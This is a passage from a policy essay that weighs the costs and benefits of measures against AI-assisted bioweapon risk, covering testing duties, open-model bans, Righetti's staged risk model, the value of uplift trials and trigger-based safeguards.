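| Measure | Cost | Deaths it must prevent | Share of 1,200 | Share of 120 |
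|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study | $2 million | 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Duty to test models | $200 million a year | 23 | 2% | 19% |
| Ban on open models | $5 billion a year | 571 | 48% | 476% |

The study is worth paying for on either estimate of the risk, if it has even a small chance of leading to something that saves lives. The testing duty looks worthwhile if the risk is large, but if the risk is small, the duty would have to remove nearly a fifth of it to be worthwhile. Tests reduce the risk only if developers act on the results.

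On the larger estimate of the risk, the ban would have to remove almost half of it to save as much as it cost. That would be difficult, because copies of earlier models are already circulating, developers in other countries would keep releasing new ones, and attackers could still try to get around the safeguards on closed models. On the smaller estimate, even a ban that worked perfectly would cost nearly five times what it saved.

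A government can therefore justify paying for the study without knowing which estimate is right, but it would need to know that to justify the ban. The smaller estimate deserves at least as much weight as the larger one, because the second survey did not show the predicted jump to 1.5%.

### An estimate built in stages

A survey answer such as 1.5% gives little indication of what would raise or lower the risk. Righetti's model for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is more informative because it multiplies six separate numbers, from how many people have the means to attempt an attack to how many would die in an epidemic.

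Righetti makes separate estimates for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, for other science graduates, and for everyone else with enough money. Multiplying the central figures for each group gives roughly these yearly chances of an epidemic:

| Group | Today's baseline | If AI greatly helps non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Other science graduates | 0.03% | 0.7% |
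| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Published total | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The published totals come from simulations, so they differ slightly from the sums of the rows. Without AI's help, most of the risk comes from a small number of experts. In the second scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Those graduates become the main source of risk. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

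Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase valued at about $100 billion. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave a smaller rise, from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti's figures are medians of the simulated results, but a comparison of costs and benefits should use the average. The average is higher because a few simulations produce very large death tolls. Multiplying a 1.05% chance by 2.5 million deaths, the model's central figure for an epidemic, gives about 26,000. None of these numbers is precise, since Righetti's 90% range for the second scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

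The model is more useful for showing which numbers matter. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to about 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also tried each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. Researchers can test laboratory success with harmless tasks, but they have no comparable way to measure how many people would try.

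Righetti concludes that a risk on this scale "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares filters and access limits to seat belts, which made driving safer without a ban on cars. This conclusion fits the figures for the second scenario, but that scenario is hypothetical. In the 2025 trial, beginners with AI completed the full set of core tasks no more often than those without it, although those tasks were easier than making influenza virus.

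### When a catastrophe can justify anything

The calculation for the ban assumed exactly 100,000 deaths, the minimum for the event in the survey. If the event killed 2.5 million people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and the same ban would be worthwhile if it prevented only 2% of them. The verdict on the ban changes only because of the death toll assumed for an event that has never happened.

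The opponents' best point is that anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any measure, however unlikely the disaster is. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, about as many as in the survey example. Casper and colleagues quote two sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the risk from human-level AI because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions".

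The same reasoning can be used against the ban. Suppose a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 occurs once every 50 years, and a ban on open models slows medical research enough that each pandemic kills 1% more people. That would cause 150,000 extra deaths per pandemic, or an average of 3,000 a year, which is more than the 1,200 a year the ban was meant to prevent. These figures are invented too, but they are no more speculative than many of those used to support the ban.

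Governments should still plan for unlikely disasters, as they do for floods and reactor accidents that most officials will never see. They should count the unlikely effects both for and against a measure, and ask what each probability is based on. A trend, a trial or a historical record can support at least a rough estimate. The case for a cheap measure rarely depends on a probability that nobody can check, but if the case for a costly measure does, it is too weak.

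### What is a study worth?

A study has value when its result could change a decision. Suppose the added risk is equally likely to be 1,200 deaths a year or 120. A safeguard would halve the risk but cost about $2.6 billion a year, the equivalent of 300 lives.

| | Large risk | Small risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always apply the safeguard | +300 | −240 | +30 |
| Never apply it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
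| Find out first, then decide | +300 | 0 | +150 |

Without further information, a government should apply the safeguard, though the case for doing so is only slightly stronger than the case against. If it could find out how large the risk was, it would apply the safeguard only when the risk was large, and would do better by 120 lives a year on average. At $8.75 million a life, that information is worth about $1 billion a year. No study would settle the question completely, but even a 1% chance of settling it would be worth about $10 million a year, roughly five times the cost of the 2025 laboratory trial.

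The best defence of what governments did in 2023 is that concern with little evidence behind it helped to pay for evidence, some of which was reassuring. The executive order commissioned the National Academies' study of biological design tools, which found that the most dangerous tasks were still out of reach. Righetti says national security concerns prompted many developers to promise to test their models' biological abilities. An industry body that leading developers had set up later paid for part of the laboratory trial. This justifies the spending on research, but not the confident claims that some people made before the results came in. Some of the studies might also have happened anyway.

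The benefit also depends on whether anyone responds to the results. According to the METR post, the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and gave researchers a baseline for what beginners can do unaided. But the main accounts of US federal policy since 2024 do not cite any such study as the reason for a measure. If officials would have made the same rules whatever the trial found, it had almost no value for policy, even if scientists learned a lot from it.

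### Regular trials, with safeguards ready

The large trials that the METR post proposes, about two a year, would produce this kind of evidence regularly. If policymakers needed constant evidence, researchers could recruit new participants continuously and give them each new model as it came out.

The plan accepts that a model may be in public use for months before a trial shows that it needs stronger safeguards. Righetti thinks this delay may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards. It would not be tolerable for a powerful open model, because nobody can reverse its release, so that model would need its trial beforehand.

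Righetti also separates the decision to build safeguards from the decision to rely on them. If engineers start building safeguards only when a trial reveals a danger, the model will either stay available without them for months or have to be withdrawn. If they start earlier, they can find weaknesses and reduce the number of innocent scientific questions that a filter refuses. Companies should therefore build safeguards based on a forecast, and decide in advance which trial results would make them essential.

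Google DeepMind takes a similar middle course in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It works on some risks immediately and defers others until there is more evidence about the abilities they depend on. But deferring a risk is safe only if somebody keeps watching for those abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes two kinds of early-warning system that a government could choose between if it wanted to write such a plan into law. In one, new evidence of danger triggers a specific safeguard. In the other, developers have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The second works badly for biology because companies can no longer rule out danger with written tests, and the trials that might replace those tests take months. A strict demand for proof of safety could therefore become a ban on new models, including safe ones.

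Triggers avoid this problem, but they have to work in both directions. If they could only tighten policy, a reassuring result would never change anything. For example, a government could make strong biological filters compulsory if a trial found that AI raised beginners' success by 15 percentage points, and relax that requirement if two large trials in a row ruled out a gain of even five points.
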